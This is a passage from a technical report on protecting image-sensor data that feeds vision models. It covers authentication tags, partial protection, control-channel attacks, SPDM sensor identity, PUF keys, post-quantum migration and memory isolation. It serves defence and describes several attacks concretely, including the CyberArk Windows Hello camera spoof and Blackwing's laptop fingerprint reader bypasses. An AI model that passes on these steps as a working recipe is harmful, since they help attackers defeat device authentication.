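| 64 bits | 18 million years | 19 billion years |

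Even a 32-bit tag is stronger than it looks. Over those 37 hours the processor would reject more than four billion lines, and a successful guess would get a single false line into one frame. A device that stopped accepting data from the camera after a few thousand failures would end the attack in less than a second. But the table assumes that guessing is the best attack, which is not true of GMAC with a short tag. Each successful forgery reveals something about *H* and makes the next one easier, so saving 0.4% of the bandwidth is a poor reason to shorten a GMAC tag.

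Ordinary transmission errors cause more trouble, because one wrong bit makes the tag check fail just as an attack does. Fowler, Chen and Johnson, engineers at the sensor maker OmniVision, estimate in *Cyber Security for CMOS Image Sensors* (2023) that an automotive sensor sends 10¹³ bits an hour. If one bit in 10¹² arrives wrong, that sensor has about ten errors an hour, and the smaller camera in the example above has nearly three. The engineers propose adding two bytes of error-correcting code to every 16 bytes of video, after which uncorrected errors would be tens of thousands of years apart. The code adds 12.5% to the data, over twenty times as much as a tag on every line.

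CSE can also help distinguish noise from tampering. The sensor applies the security protection before adding the safety checksum, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program* (2023). Noise on the cable will almost always make both the tag and the checksum fail, so a wrong tag with a correct checksum suggests tampering or a mismatched key. Attackers can still disguise tampering as noise by leaving the checksum wrong.

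### The gaps that partial protection leaves

Computing tags uses power and warms the sensor, and a warmer sensor produces a noisier picture. In *Security framework protects automotive image sensor data*, Hawkes and Wietfeldt, the co-chairs of MIPI's security group, make this their main argument for partial protection, which lets a sensor protect only the most important parts of each frame.

Fowler and colleagues show how much this weakens the guarantee. If the sensor protects *x* pixels chosen at random out of *y*, and an attacker changes one pixel, the change goes unnoticed with probability

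1 − x/y

Leaving just one of 134 million pixels unauthenticated gives an attacker a 1 in 134 million chance of an undetected forgery. That is far above the 2⁻⁹⁰ that the engineers give as the usual limit.

That standard is stricter than most cameras need, because changing one pixel rarely changes what a model detects. The patch in the Ritsumeikan experiments covered about 80 lines. If the sensor picked each line with a 10% chance, independently in every frame, such a patch would go undetected in about one frame in 4,600. Random selection could detect a sustained attack quickly with a tenth of the work.

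A regular pattern gives much less protection. If the sensor always protects every tenth line, an attacker can leave those lines unchanged and alter the other 72 lines of the patch without ever triggering an alarm. If the software averages neighbouring lines when it shrinks the picture for the model, the patch would keep about nine-tenths of its strength.

In the line and pixel variants of CSE, the two chips agree on a regular pattern by setting where to start, how much to keep, how much to skip and where to stop. Keeping these settings secret would not help for long if they stayed fixed, because an attacker could alter one line at a time and see which changes the processor rejects. CSE lets the level of protection vary from frame to frame, which a designer could use to make the pattern harder to predict. Protecting the whole frame is safer for a camera whose pictures control a vehicle.

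### The control channel

If the link protects every pixel but not the commands to the sensor, an attacker on the I2C wires can set a very short exposure at night, lower the frame rate or, on many sensors, switch on a built-in test pattern. The sensor then produces useless images with valid authentication tags.

An unprotected control channel can expose the processor as well as the sensor data. Noori and Shepherd cite an attack called ConfuSense, in which injected commands changed the operating modes and sampling rates of a drone's sensors and disrupted the data reaching the flight controller. They also cite a flaw in Bosch sensor software, where a malformed reply from a fake sensor could corrupt the processor's memory.

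MIPI did not release a standard for protecting these commands until December 2025, 20 months after CSE 2.0 appeared. MIPI Alliance's *What’s New in MIPI Security* describes the standard, Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) 1.0, as adding tags and optional encryption to the I2C-based control channel, all the way from the processor to the sensor.

Fowler and colleagues calculate that a protected command needs at least about 48 bytes, because the nonce, the encrypted command and the tag are each at least 16 bytes long. Most ordinary commands are only a few bytes long. On an I2C bus running at 400 kilobits per second, 48 bytes take about 1.1 milliseconds to send. That is acceptable for an exposure change in each frame, but sending 1,000 settings one by one at start-up would take more than a second. Putting many settings into one protected message avoids most of this delay.

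*Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors* (Rota, 2023) describes a less demanding method from the sensor maker onsemi. The sensor includes its most important settings in extra lines of the video and protects them with authentication tags. The processor can then detect that someone has changed the exposure, but it cannot prevent the change.

Noori and Shepherd take a stricter approach by locking the settings. Once trusted software has configured the accelerometer, a hardware switch disconnects it from all software until the next restart. A camera can't lock all its settings, because it has to keep adjusting its exposure as the light changes. It could still lock those that should never change while it is running, such as the resolution.

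### Protecting the whole path or each cable

CSE protects data from the sensor chip to the processor chip, whatever lies between them. Link-layer security, the main alternative, protects one cable at a time, using the communication chips at each end. MACsec is a standard for this on Ethernet. ASA Motion Link, from a group of car manufacturers and suppliers called the Automotive SerDes Alliance, covers direct camera cables in cars.

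*Security of SerDes-based connection* (Lachner and Völker, 2020) describes the alliance's planned protection. Each packet carries an AES-GMAC tag computed over its header, counter and contents. To save space, the sender transmits only the last eight bits of the 64-bit counter, and the receiver keeps track of the rest. Adding encryption takes little extra circuitry.

In a typical car camera, link-layer security protects only the long cable between the two bridge chips that pack and unpack the image. The short connections from the sensor to the first chip and from the second chip to the processor carry unprotected data, and each bridge chip can read and change all the data that passes through it.

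| Position of the interposer | Link-layer security | End-to-end security (CSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the sensor and the first bridge chip | Misses it | Detects it |
| On the long cable | Detects it | Detects it |
| Between the second bridge chip and the processor | Misses it | Detects it |
| A bridge chip that is itself false or compromised | Misses it | Detects changes to protected data |

The published attacks on CSI-2 wires targeted the kind of short connection that link-layer security does not protect. Phones and many drones connect the sensor directly to the processor, so ASA Motion Link, which protects long cables, does not help them.

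In *Comprehensive Security Framework of ASA*, Matheus and Zerna (2023) argue that link-layer security is a better foundation for cars than end-to-end security. Their example has four cameras and two processors, one for driving and one for parking. Link-layer security requires four protected connections, one per cable. End-to-end security requires eight, because each camera must share keys with both processors. With link-layer security, sensor and processor manufacturers also don't have to support each other's security features. Designers can still add end-to-end protection for the data that need it.

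The argument about complexity is reasonable, but it leaves the problem of an interposer inside the camera housing unsolved. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Matheus worked for BMW and Zerna for Aviva Links, which makes ASA chips, while MIPI promotes its own standard. Link-layer security may be enough for a car that only has to resist tampering with exposed cables. If the threat includes repairers or owners who can open the camera, the sensor itself has to generate the tag.

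The two methods can also work together. Telematics Wire's *MIPI & ASA enter liaison agreement to benefit automotive industry* reports that the two organisations agreed to develop a way of carrying CSI-2 directly over ASA Motion Link. A sensor's own tags could then pass through the ASA chips unchanged. With end-to-end protection, however, a bridge chip cannot crop or brighten a protected picture without causing the tag check to fail.

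### The cost inside the sensor

The hardest place to add cryptography is the sensor chip, which manufacturers often build with older processes that suit analogue circuits. *Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), from Ritsumeikan University, gives one of the few detailed estimates of the circuitry required. The team designed a tag circuit for a 2-megapixel sensor and used design software, not a finished chip, to estimate that it would need about 67,000 basic logic gates and 0.86 square millimetres in a 0.18-micrometre process. The team also simulated an attack on an unprotected link, and a traffic-sign classifier mistook all 50 stop signs for 60 km/h signs.

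Ascon, a family of algorithms for small devices, may be cheaper than AES. The US standards agency NIST has standardised it as SP 800-232. Ascon encrypts data and computes a tag in one operation, which Noori and Shepherd measured on a programmable chip running at 100 MHz:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Encrypting and tagging one 4-byte reading | 15 clock cycles, or 0.15 microseconds |
| Whole path from sensor request to verified reading | 5,191 cycles, or 52 microseconds |
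| Size of each reading | 4 bytes before protection, 24 after |
| Logic blocks in the whole system | 1,954 before, 5,104 after |
| Estimated power of the whole system | 118 milliwatts before, 368 after |

Nearly all of the time was spent fetching data from the slow accelerometer, so cryptography added negligible delay. The tripling of power use matters more for a battery-powered device, but it is a software estimate for a programmable chip, which generally uses more power than a custom one. The sixfold growth in data comes from the tiny size of the readings and would not happen with video.

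SensorGuard-RV starts encryption in a controller on the processor's side, which leaves the wire from the sensor unprotected. Noori and Shepherd assume that the accelerometer and its wiring are genuine. Their results show the overhead of Ascon, but an interposer on the sensor's wires would defeat the system.

Ascon could probably keep up with a camera. According to *YAVIN*, its fast version processes 128 bits in eight rounds of calculation. Noori and Shepherd's circuit performs two rounds per clock cycle, so a similar circuit running at 100 MHz could process about 3.2 gigabits per second, four times what the example camera needs.

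Smaller circuits are slower. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Implementations, Attacks, and Countermeasures* (2023) describes a very compact Ascon design that takes 512 cycles for each round. At 100 MHz, its throughput would be about 2 megabits per second, which is plenty for a control channel but far too slow for video. On one programmable chip, a design nearly twice as fast as another took up more than eight times the area. CSE's two suites use only AES, so a camera using Ascon would need its own scheme.

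Some researchers want to protect the image even earlier. *RACSen* scrambles pixel values during analogue-to-digital conversion, with a reported overhead of 11.11% (Tabrizchi, Taheri and colleagues, 2024). Part of the evidence for its strength is that scrambling changes 99.9% of the pixels. This suggests that the picture becomes unrecognisable, but it is a weak test of whether an attacker can alter it unnoticed. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) puts the protection inside each pixel, using a special circuit because ordinary encryption hardware would make the pixels far too large.

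Moving the protection earlier shortens the stretch where an attacker can falsify the image before the sensor computes a tag, but cannot remove it.

### Products and the closed specification

Sensors with built-in tags are already on the market. Rota, who works for onsemi, says the company began adding security features to its image sensors in 2018, well before CSE 2.0. *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard* (Traiger, 2025) describes OmniVision's OX08D20, an 8-megapixel sensor for cars that supports the new standard. OmniVision planned samples for November 2025 and mass production for the last quarter of 2026. The company says the sensor uses about as much power as its predecessor, which suggests that the security circuits draw little power, although other changes to the chip may have offset what they use.

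The processor needs matching hardware. Synopsys, which licenses circuit designs to chip makers, offers a CSE 2.0 module that can handle up to 60 gigabits per second, according to its *MIPI CSE 2.0 Security Module*. The module supports up to 16 separate security configurations, so one processor can use different keys for different cameras (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026, *Securing Camera Data*). NXP's *High Speed SerDes* lists a preproduction ASA chip with link-layer authentication and encryption.

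Buyers and independent researchers cannot easily check how well any of these products implement the standard, because MIPI makes its security specifications available only to members. The algorithms it uses are public and well studied, and MIPI Alliance lists Intel, NVIDIA, Bosch, Sony and other large companies as contributors to the standard. But failures in such systems often come from how designers combine sound algorithms. For example, a nonce that repeats after a restart would break GMAC's protection against forged messages, even if AES is secure.

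Pisipati and Elias's companies, Synopsys and NVIDIA, produced sets of inputs with the correct outputs, which a manufacturer can use to confirm that its chip computes tags and encryption correctly. Each test covers a single calculation, so a chip could pass them all and still reuse nonces. To find that fault, a tester would have to restart the camera repeatedly and compare the nonces and keys it uses each time.

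## Proving which sensor is attached, and managing its keys

An authentication tag proves only that whoever computed it had the right key. If a manufacturer loads the same key into every camera of one model, an attacker who extracts it from a scrapped unit can forge valid frames for all the others. If the processor agrees on a key with any device connected to it, an attacker can plug in a false sensor and obtain a key that way. The processor therefore has to verify which sensor is attached before it accepts any tag.

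MIPI's camera security specifications use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to prove which sensor is attached and manage its keys, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework*. SPDM comes from DMTF, an industry body that sets standards for managing computer hardware, and works with many kinds of component. For example, *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) uses it in a computer's start-up firmware to refuse devices the owner has not approved.

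### An SPDM session

SPDM calls the component that starts the conversation the requester and the other the responder. In a camera, the processor would normally be the requester and the sensor the responder. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) sets out this order:

1. The two chips agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
2. The processor obtains the sensor's certificate, a signed document that links the sensor's public key to its manufacturer. Other certificates may connect it to a root certificate that the processor already trusts.
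3. The processor sends a challenge that it has never used before.
4. The sensor signs the challenge with its private key, and the processor checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. The processor asks for measurements, usually hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the sensor's firmware and settings, and compares them with approved values.
6. The chips exchange the data they need to calculate shared session keys, and confirm that they have the same ones.

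The certificate is public, so a fake sensor can copy a real sensor's certificate and send it. But the fake sensor can't produce a valid signature, because it doesn't have the matching private key.

| Attack | Step that stops it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor with a home-made certificate | Certificate check | No trusted root has signed it |
| False sensor with a copied certificate | Signature | The attacker lacks the private key |
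| Recording of a genuine sensor's handshake | Fresh challenge | The old signature covers an old challenge |
| Genuine sensor with altered firmware | Measurement | The hash does not match an approved value |
| Interposer that forwards the handshake, then sends its own video | Signed key exchange | The interposer cannot calculate the session key |

The last attack shows why a challenge is not enough. An interposer can pass the challenge to the real sensor, return the real signature and then disconnect the sensor. To prevent this, SPDM ties the sensor's identity to the session key. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the processor picks a secret number *a* and sends *A* = *gᵃ*, where *g* is a public value. The sensor picks a secret *b* and sends *B* = *gᵇ*. Each can then calculate the same shared secret:

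Bᵃ = Aᵇ = gᵃᵇ

Finding *a* from *A* is believed to be infeasible in the mathematical group used, so an interposer that sees both *A* and *B* still cannot calculate the secret. It could replace *A* with its own value, but the sensor signs a hash of the whole exchange, so the signature would fail when the processor checked it against the *A* it originally sent.

According to *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023), either side can later ask to replace the session keys without repeating the handshake.

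By default, only the sensor has to prove its identity, so an attacker can connect a false processor to a genuine sensor, open a session and receive its pictures. This breaches privacy but does not put false pictures into the model, because the real processor does not share that session's keys. SPDM also supports mutual authentication, in which the sensor checks the processor's identity too. This matters more for a nursery camera than for a sensor that counts boxes on a conveyor belt.

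Measurements are less conclusive than signatures, because the sensor itself reports them. An attacker who has taken over the code that calculates the hash can make it report the hash of the original firmware. One of DMTF's certificate models reduces this risk by letting the sensor derive a second key pair partly from its firmware. If the firmware changes, the key pair changes and no longer matches the old certificate. This works only if the code that derives the key pair is protected from alteration.

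None of these steps checks the scene. A genuine sensor pointed at a screen completes the handshake and sends valid tags.

### Putting a key into the sensor

The manufacturer gives the sensor its key pair during or after production. DMTF leaves the details to manufacturers but strongly recommends a different key for each device, generated from strong random numbers.

A factory computer can generate the sensor's key pair and write the private key into the sensor, but a break-in at the factory could expose the keys of every sensor it has made. It is safer for the sensor to generate its own pair and export only the public key, which the manufacturer certifies. SPDM includes a message for requesting such a certificate. Either way, the sensor has to retain the private key when the power is off, and an attacker with laboratory equipment may be able to read it from the chip's memory.

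A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so two chips with the same design give different outputs. The chip recreates its key from these differences each time it needs the key, instead of storing it. *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (2023) points out that the factory then does not have to load a key. The factory still has to certify the resulting public key, because otherwise the processor could not tell a genuine sensor's PUF from a counterfeiter's.

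Image sensors are natural candidates because they contain millions of slightly different pixels. However, a pixel that reads just above the average today may read just below it when the chip is warmer, while a key has to be exactly right every time. Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and Sánchez-Azqueta (2024), in *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions*, describe the usual solution, a fuzzy extractor. At the factory, the chip measures its response *w*, picks a random codeword *c* from an error-correcting code, and stores

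h = w ⊕ c

Later it measures a slightly different response *w′* and calculates

w′ ⊕ h = c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′)

The result is the original codeword with errors wherever the two measurements differ. If there are few enough errors, the code corrects them and the chip recovers *c*, from which it derives the key. The stored value *h* does not have to be secret if the response is unpredictable enough.

Suppose 5% of the response bits are wrong at each start. A 128-bit key taken directly from the response would be correct only about once in 700 starts. If the chip uses 15 response bits for each key bit and takes a majority vote, the key is wrong about once in 43,000 starts. This takes 1,920 response bits, a tiny fraction of a modern sensor's pixels. In practice, designers use more efficient codes.

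Error correction needs circuitry that a sensor may not be able to spare. The Ritsumeikan tag circuit uses a reverse fuzzy extractor, which moves the harder part of the correction to the processor.

Some dedicated PUF circuits almost never fail. *ASCH-PUF* (2023) cites a design for smart-card chips with a key error rate of 2 × 10⁻³⁸. That figure does not apply to keys made from pixels. *A Self-Regulated and Reconfigurable CMOS Physically Unclonable Function Featuring Zero-Overhead Stabilization* (2021) identifies stability across manufacturing, voltage and temperature variations as the main difficulty even for purpose-built circuits. A car's camera has to start in both freezing and hot weather, so a manufacturer would need to measure the error rate across that whole range, and again after years of ageing.

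Pixel-based keys also have a weakness that an ordinary PUF does not, because images from the sensor can reveal the pixel differences the keys depend on. Photo response non-uniformity, the pixels' unequal response to the same amount of light, leaves a faint pattern in every picture. Anyone with enough pictures can average out the scenes and estimate the pattern, which is how forensic examiners match a photograph to a camera. A secret key should therefore not depend on this pattern. A safer design would use differences that the sensor corrects before it outputs the image, and would block any test mode that reveals them.

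### Replacing a broken sensor

If a stone breaks a car's front camera, the processor must accept a genuine replacement and refuse a rogue one. When MIPI Alliance (2024) announced its camera framework, it listed illegitimate and substandard sensors among the risks the framework addresses. SPDM offers two ways to recognise a sensor, and they work very differently when a sensor is replaced.

With certificates, the processor accepts any sensor whose certificate leads back to a trusted root, so a garage can fit a new one without changing any settings. A genuine sensor stolen from another car would also work, but it would still send true pictures, so the main harm would be the theft. An extracted private key is much more dangerous, because the attacker can load it into a false sensor that every car with the same trusted root will accept. Researchers have already extracted signing keys from consumer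 cameras. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate, but a device that is rarely online may not receive the notice.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can store the sensor's own public key in the processor at the factory. A private key extracted from that sensor then works only in that device, but the processor also rejects a genuine replacement sensor until someone authorised adds its public key.

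A combination is probably best for vehicles. The processor would require a valid certificate, remember the particular sensor, and accept a different one only after an authorised person approves the change. Authorising only the manufacturer's own garages would stop independent repairers from replacing a camera, while authorising owners would offer little protection against those who want to feed in false pictures.

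The approval process also has to be as secure as the link. The security company Neodyme published an analysis of a laptop fingerprint reader that encrypted its connection with a key shared by the sensor and the computer. The sensor allowed the researcher to overwrite this key with a new one without knowing the old one, and a short program could then read fingerprint images at about 15 frames per second.

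### Laptop sensors that Windows trusted

The best-documented cases of false sensors involve Windows Hello, which accepts a fingerprint or a face. In 2021, the security company CyberArk built a USB device that got past the face login. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) explains how the device worked.

A compatible camera has a colour sensor and an infrared sensor. It identifies itself with descriptors, which are blocks of data listing its manufacturer, model and capabilities. USB has no built-in way to verify these descriptors, so the team copied those of a commercial camera onto a development board. They found that Windows used only the infrared images. When the board sent genuine infrared images of the user alongside colour images of SpongeBob, Windows unlocked the computer.

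Windows accepted just one infrared frame and one completely black frame, but rejected the infrared frame on its own. Tsarfati suspected that it checked for a change between frames as a sign of a live person, but the team did not confirm this. The attacker needs physical access to the computer and an infrared picture of the victim, which a camera hidden in a lift could take.

In July 2021, Microsoft released a fix that makes Windows accept only trusted cameras for face login (*KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466*, 2021). Existing users had to confirm their PIN once after the update. For new users, Windows automatically trusts the camera they use to register their face. Users can also block all external cameras from face login.

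This made the attack harder but did not give the camera a secret it could use to prove its identity. In August 2021, CyberArk assessed that an attacker could still get in by copying an external camera that the computer already trusted.

Microsoft's stronger option, Enhanced Sign-in Security, needs compatible hardware. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, it is on by default in Copilot+ PCs, and while it is on, Windows blocks sensors that do not support it. Compatible fingerprint readers contain a Microsoft-issued certificate from the factory and use it to set up a secure session, much as in SPDM. For cameras, the documentation describes a protected path into isolated memory but no certificate. External cameras are not supported, which excludes CyberArk's USB device. It is less clear what would happen if someone opened the laptop and replaced the built-in camera.

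Microsoft also has a protocol for authenticating fingerprint readers, the Secure Device Connection Protocol (SDCP). It checks that the reader is genuine, that its firmware is unaltered and that the result is not a replay. In 2023, at Microsoft's request, the security company Blackwing Intelligence tested three laptops with widely used readers. After three months, it could bypass the fingerprint check on all three every time, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft misses own protocol, laptop fingerprint biometrics defeated in test*.

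All three readers compared fingerprints inside the sensor and sent only the result. This keeps the fingerprint data off the computer, but a false sensor can send a false "match". 9to5Mac's *Windows Hello fingerprint security tests failed on top three laptops* reproduces Blackwing's account of each attack:

- **Microsoft Surface Pro Type Cover.** The reader did not use SDCP, encryption or any other authentication. The team unplugged it, connected a Raspberry Pi that gave the same identification numbers, and sent a message reporting a successful login.
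- **Lenovo ThinkPad T14s.** The reader supported SDCP, but it was switched off in favour of a custom encrypted connection. The software protected the key for that connection with a second key, derived from the laptop's product name and serial number. Both are printed on a sticker underneath the laptop. The team used them to get into the reader and register an attacker's fingerprint under the owner's identity.
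- **Dell Inspiron 15.** The reader used SDCP under Windows but not under Linux, and kept a separate list of fingerprints for each. The team started Linux and registered an attacker's fingerprint with the owner's identity number. They then restarted Windows and used an interposer to change an unprotected message that told the reader which list to use.

The Dell attack is the most relevant to a well-designed camera because the sensor was genuine and its secure protocol was running, but the protocol did not cover the configuration message. A camera that authenticates its video but not its control channel has the same kind of gap.

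Blackwing praised SDCP's design but said that manufacturers seemed to misunderstand some of its aims and that it covered only a small part of what a typical device does (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Blackwing's chief executive, Jesse D'Aguanno, later said that the three sensor makers had fixed their chips, but Dark Reading could not confirm this (*Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs*).

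### The time a handshake takes

Manufacturers may be tempted to leave authentication off because it delays a camera's first picture. A driver who reverses right after starting the car needs the rear view immediately.

SPDM lets the processor skip some steps. The processor can save the sensor's responses about versions and algorithms and reuse them after a restart. It can also request a hash of the sensor's certificates and download the certificates only if the hash has changed. The signed key exchange also proves the sensor's identity, so a separate challenge is not always necessary.

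MIPI Alliance has announced an optional mode that will halve the handshake operations needed before secure video can start. Sensors will be able to support the old and new modes, and processors may need only a software update. The announcement omits which operations the new mode removes and how many milliseconds it saves.

MIPI planned to include the mode in version 1.1 of its Camera Security and Camera Security Profiles specifications in mid-2026. Two companion specifications that complete the feature, including version 2.1 of CSE, were to follow later in the year. As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the 1.1 versions had been released.

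### When the algorithms age

A car sold in 2027 may still be on the road in 2042 with the same camera. The camera's cryptography has to stay secure for that long, or the manufacturer has to be able to replace it. The consequences of a broken algorithm depend on where the camera uses it.

| Part of the system | Common algorithms | Result if the algorithm fails | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor's signature | RSA, ECDSA | An attacker can impersonate a genuine sensor | ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, with new keys and certificates |
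| Key exchange | Diffie–Hellman | An attacker can work out session keys from the handshake | ML-KEM |
| Tags and encryption on the video | AES-GMAC, AES-CMAC, AES-CTR | An attacker can forge or read frames even if the handshake is sound | Another symmetric algorithm, probably with new circuits |

The signature and key exchange use public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Tags and video encryption use symmetric cryptography, in which both sides share a secret key. A quantum computer would weaken symmetric cryptography much less, and CSE's 256-bit keys leave a wide security margin.

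SPDM 1.4, from May 2025, added the three NIST-standardised post-quantum algorithms in the table. In a 2024 plan, DMTF described signatures as the immediate need and proposed starting with devices whose public keys the manufacturer had stored in advance, because the standard for post-quantum certificates was not yet ready. DMTF's public reference code, *libspdm*, now supports version 1.4.

MIPI released its first camera security specifications in October 2024, seven months before SPDM 1.4 came out, so it cannot have written them for SPDM 1.4's final post-quantum features. MIPI's announcement of the faster-start mode does not mention post-quantum algorithms.

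Post-quantum signatures would also lengthen the handshake. An ECDSA signature is commonly 64 bytes long, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA is 2,420. Over a 400-kilobit-per-second I2C bus, sending one signature would take about 54 milliseconds instead of 1.4. A chain of three certificates, each with an ML-DSA public key and signature, would add about a quarter of a second whenever the processor had to download it.

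The need to migrate became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

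The statement names no algorithms, so a camera manufacturer cannot tell from it whether the findings affect the handshake, the tags or neither. Moving to SPDM 1.4's post-quantum algorithms would replace the signatures and key exchange but leave the AES tags on the video unchanged. An earlier finding concerned AES. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) records that in July Anthropic's Claude found weaknesses in reduced versions of the algorithm, which are simpler than the version used in products. No production system was compromised.

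Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). It also asked operators to make their algorithms easy to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An image sensor with fixed cryptographic circuits is a clear example of equipment that an update may not fix, although the NSA's advice was not aimed at carmakers.

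Attackers who record encrypted traffic now may be able to decrypt it years later. For a camera, that threatens the privacy of old video but not the integrity of the model's input, because a frame forged after the session has ended is useless. Authentication only has to hold while the camera is in use, so a manufacturer can protect cars already on the road by replacing the vulnerable algorithm before anyone can exploit it, as long as the sensor can run the new one.

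SPDM lets two chips avoid public-key cryptography altogether by deriving new keys for each session from a secret key they already share. This would suit a sensor too small for post-quantum signatures, but someone has to load the secret into both chips in a trusted place, and do it again whenever a garage replaces the camera.

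## Protecting the image after the link ends

Once the processor has checked the sensor's tag, the frame lies unprotected in ordinary memory, and the image signal processor (ISP) then changes every pixel. If the sensor computed its tag over the raw frame *x*, the model receives ISP(*x*), and

MAC(K, ISP(x)) ≠ MAC(K, x)

The sensor's tag therefore cannot be used to check the model's input. Malware that can write to the memory between the ISP and the model can replace the image without causing any check to fail.

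Comparing the ISP's output with the raw frame gives some protection. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, tolerates deviations of up to 15% to 18% and describes the comparison as a heuristic, not a cryptographic guarantee. The false patch in the Ritsumeikan experiments would cover less than 0.1% of the Sony sensor's pixels, so a limit averaged over the whole picture would probably miss it. For a stronger guarantee, the designer has to keep the attacker away from the picture at every stage of processing.

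### Isolating the ISP and the model

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. Arm's TrustZone, a common example, divides memory and peripherals between a secure world and a normal world. The operating system and apps run in the normal world and cannot read or write secure memory. If the camera receiver, the ISP, the frame buffers and the model all belong to the secure world, an attacker who takes over the operating system still cannot alter the image.

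An easier approach is to leave the camera software in the normal world and check that nobody has tampered with the operating system. But an attacker can break in just after the check. *Vronicle* (2021), a system for proving where a video came from, reduces this risk by having Google's attestation service check the phone before and after recording. The app ties both reports to the same new key, signs the video with that key and then erases the key. An attacker who could undo the tampering before the second check might still escape detection. *Vronicle* also offers a stronger version that runs the camera app inside TrustZone.

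However, moving a whole camera system into the secure world makes that world larger and easier to attack. In *ProvCam*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that the secure world then contains an operating system and drivers for the sensor, the ISP and the video encoder. Attackers have compromised secure worlds of this kind before.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, avoid this on microcontrollers, the small processors in cheap sensors. They combine the sensor driver and the model's code into one program that runs in the normal world under temporary protection:

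1. The secure world compares a hash of the program with a stored value and blocks all other software from the program's memory.
2. When a request arrives, the secure world switches off interrupts, so no other software can run until the program finishes.
3. The program reads the sensor and immediately runs the model on the result.
4. The secure world blocks access to the memory again and signs the answer, together with the identity of the program and the model.

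The trusted code was 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the whole program ran in the secure world. Isolation added 0.83 milliseconds to a 1,161-millisecond inference, and the signature took another 230 milliseconds. The test board had only 64 kilobytes of secure memory, so the 76-kilobyte model would not have fit there. However, the board can't respond to anything else for more than a second per picture, which is fine for a meter reader but not for a drone.

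Kiri and colleagues assume that the secure code has no flaws and that the model's supplier wrote the sensor driver correctly. They also exclude attackers who modify the hardware. In their camera demonstration, the pictures arrived over UART, a serial connection with no built-in authentication. An attacker with a device inserted into that connection could supply a false picture and obtain a valid proof that the model had processed it correctly.

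### Controlling access to memory

Many peripherals can read and write memory directly, without involving the main processor. A compromised network chip could use this direct memory access to overwrite a frame, even if the processor blocked all untrusted software from the buffer. VECODI therefore needs a controller that applies the secure and normal labels to peripherals too.

Larger chips use an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks every address a peripheral requests against a table of permitted regions. A network chip allowed to use only its own buffers can't reach the camera's. This works only if the attacker can't change the table, so an IOMMU that the main operating system controls gives no protection once the attacker has taken over that system.

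An IOMMU also can't stop someone from tapping the wires between the processor and a separate memory chip. The processor can encrypt and authenticate everything it stores there, but Liu and colleagues knew of no device that did this for the whole camera pipeline. For ProvCam, they designed a camera module with the sensor, ISP, video encoder and signing circuit in one sealed package.

A processed frame in their prototype takes up about 22 million bits, which is expensive to store inside the module. ProvCam instead puts the frame in the device's untrusted memory and calculates a hash as it leaves and another as it returns. It accepts the frame only if

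H(frame sent out) = H(frame read back)

No key is needed because both calculations take place inside the module. Substituting an older frame also fails because its hash would not match the current frame's.

At first, the hashes differed even for untouched frames. The ISP wrote pixels row by row, while the encoder read them in blocks, so the same data reached the two hash circuits in a different order. A small buffer that puts the returning pixels back into rows solved the problem. The design needs about 54 million extra transistors, compared with 182 million if the buffer held a full frame. It records 1,280 × 720 video at 60 frames per second using less than one extra watt.

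ProvCam makes signed recordings and does not feed a live model. If a frame fails the comparison, the module withholds its signature only once the video is finished, which would be far too late for a car. The same pair of hashes could protect frames between an ISP and a model if the processor waited for each frame's result before acting on that frame. The design also assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody can open the package and tamper with the chips.

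### Sending the picture to a separate accelerator

Some edge computers run the model on a separate accelerator connected by PCI Express (PCIe), the usual high-speed link inside computers. An interposer on this link can alter the image after the ISP has processed it. PCIe has an optional feature, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), that encrypts and authenticates the packets. *PCIe Security*, by michaeltien8901, explains that the host first verifies the accelerator's identity with SPDM, the protocol that MIPI also uses for sensors. The host then exchanges link keys over a secure session and installs them in the hardware at both ends.

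Unlike IDE, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls which software can use the accelerator. It works with confidential virtual machines, isolated software environments whose memory is closed to the rest of the computer. TDISP lets such a machine verify an accelerator and then allow it to read frames directly from private memory. This is faster than passing each frame through shared memory, as the machine would otherwise have to do.

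Both chips have to support these standards, and the accelerator's firmware has to be trustworthy because it handles the unencrypted picture. Vulners' *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* reports several flaws in the specification itself that a local attacker could exploit.

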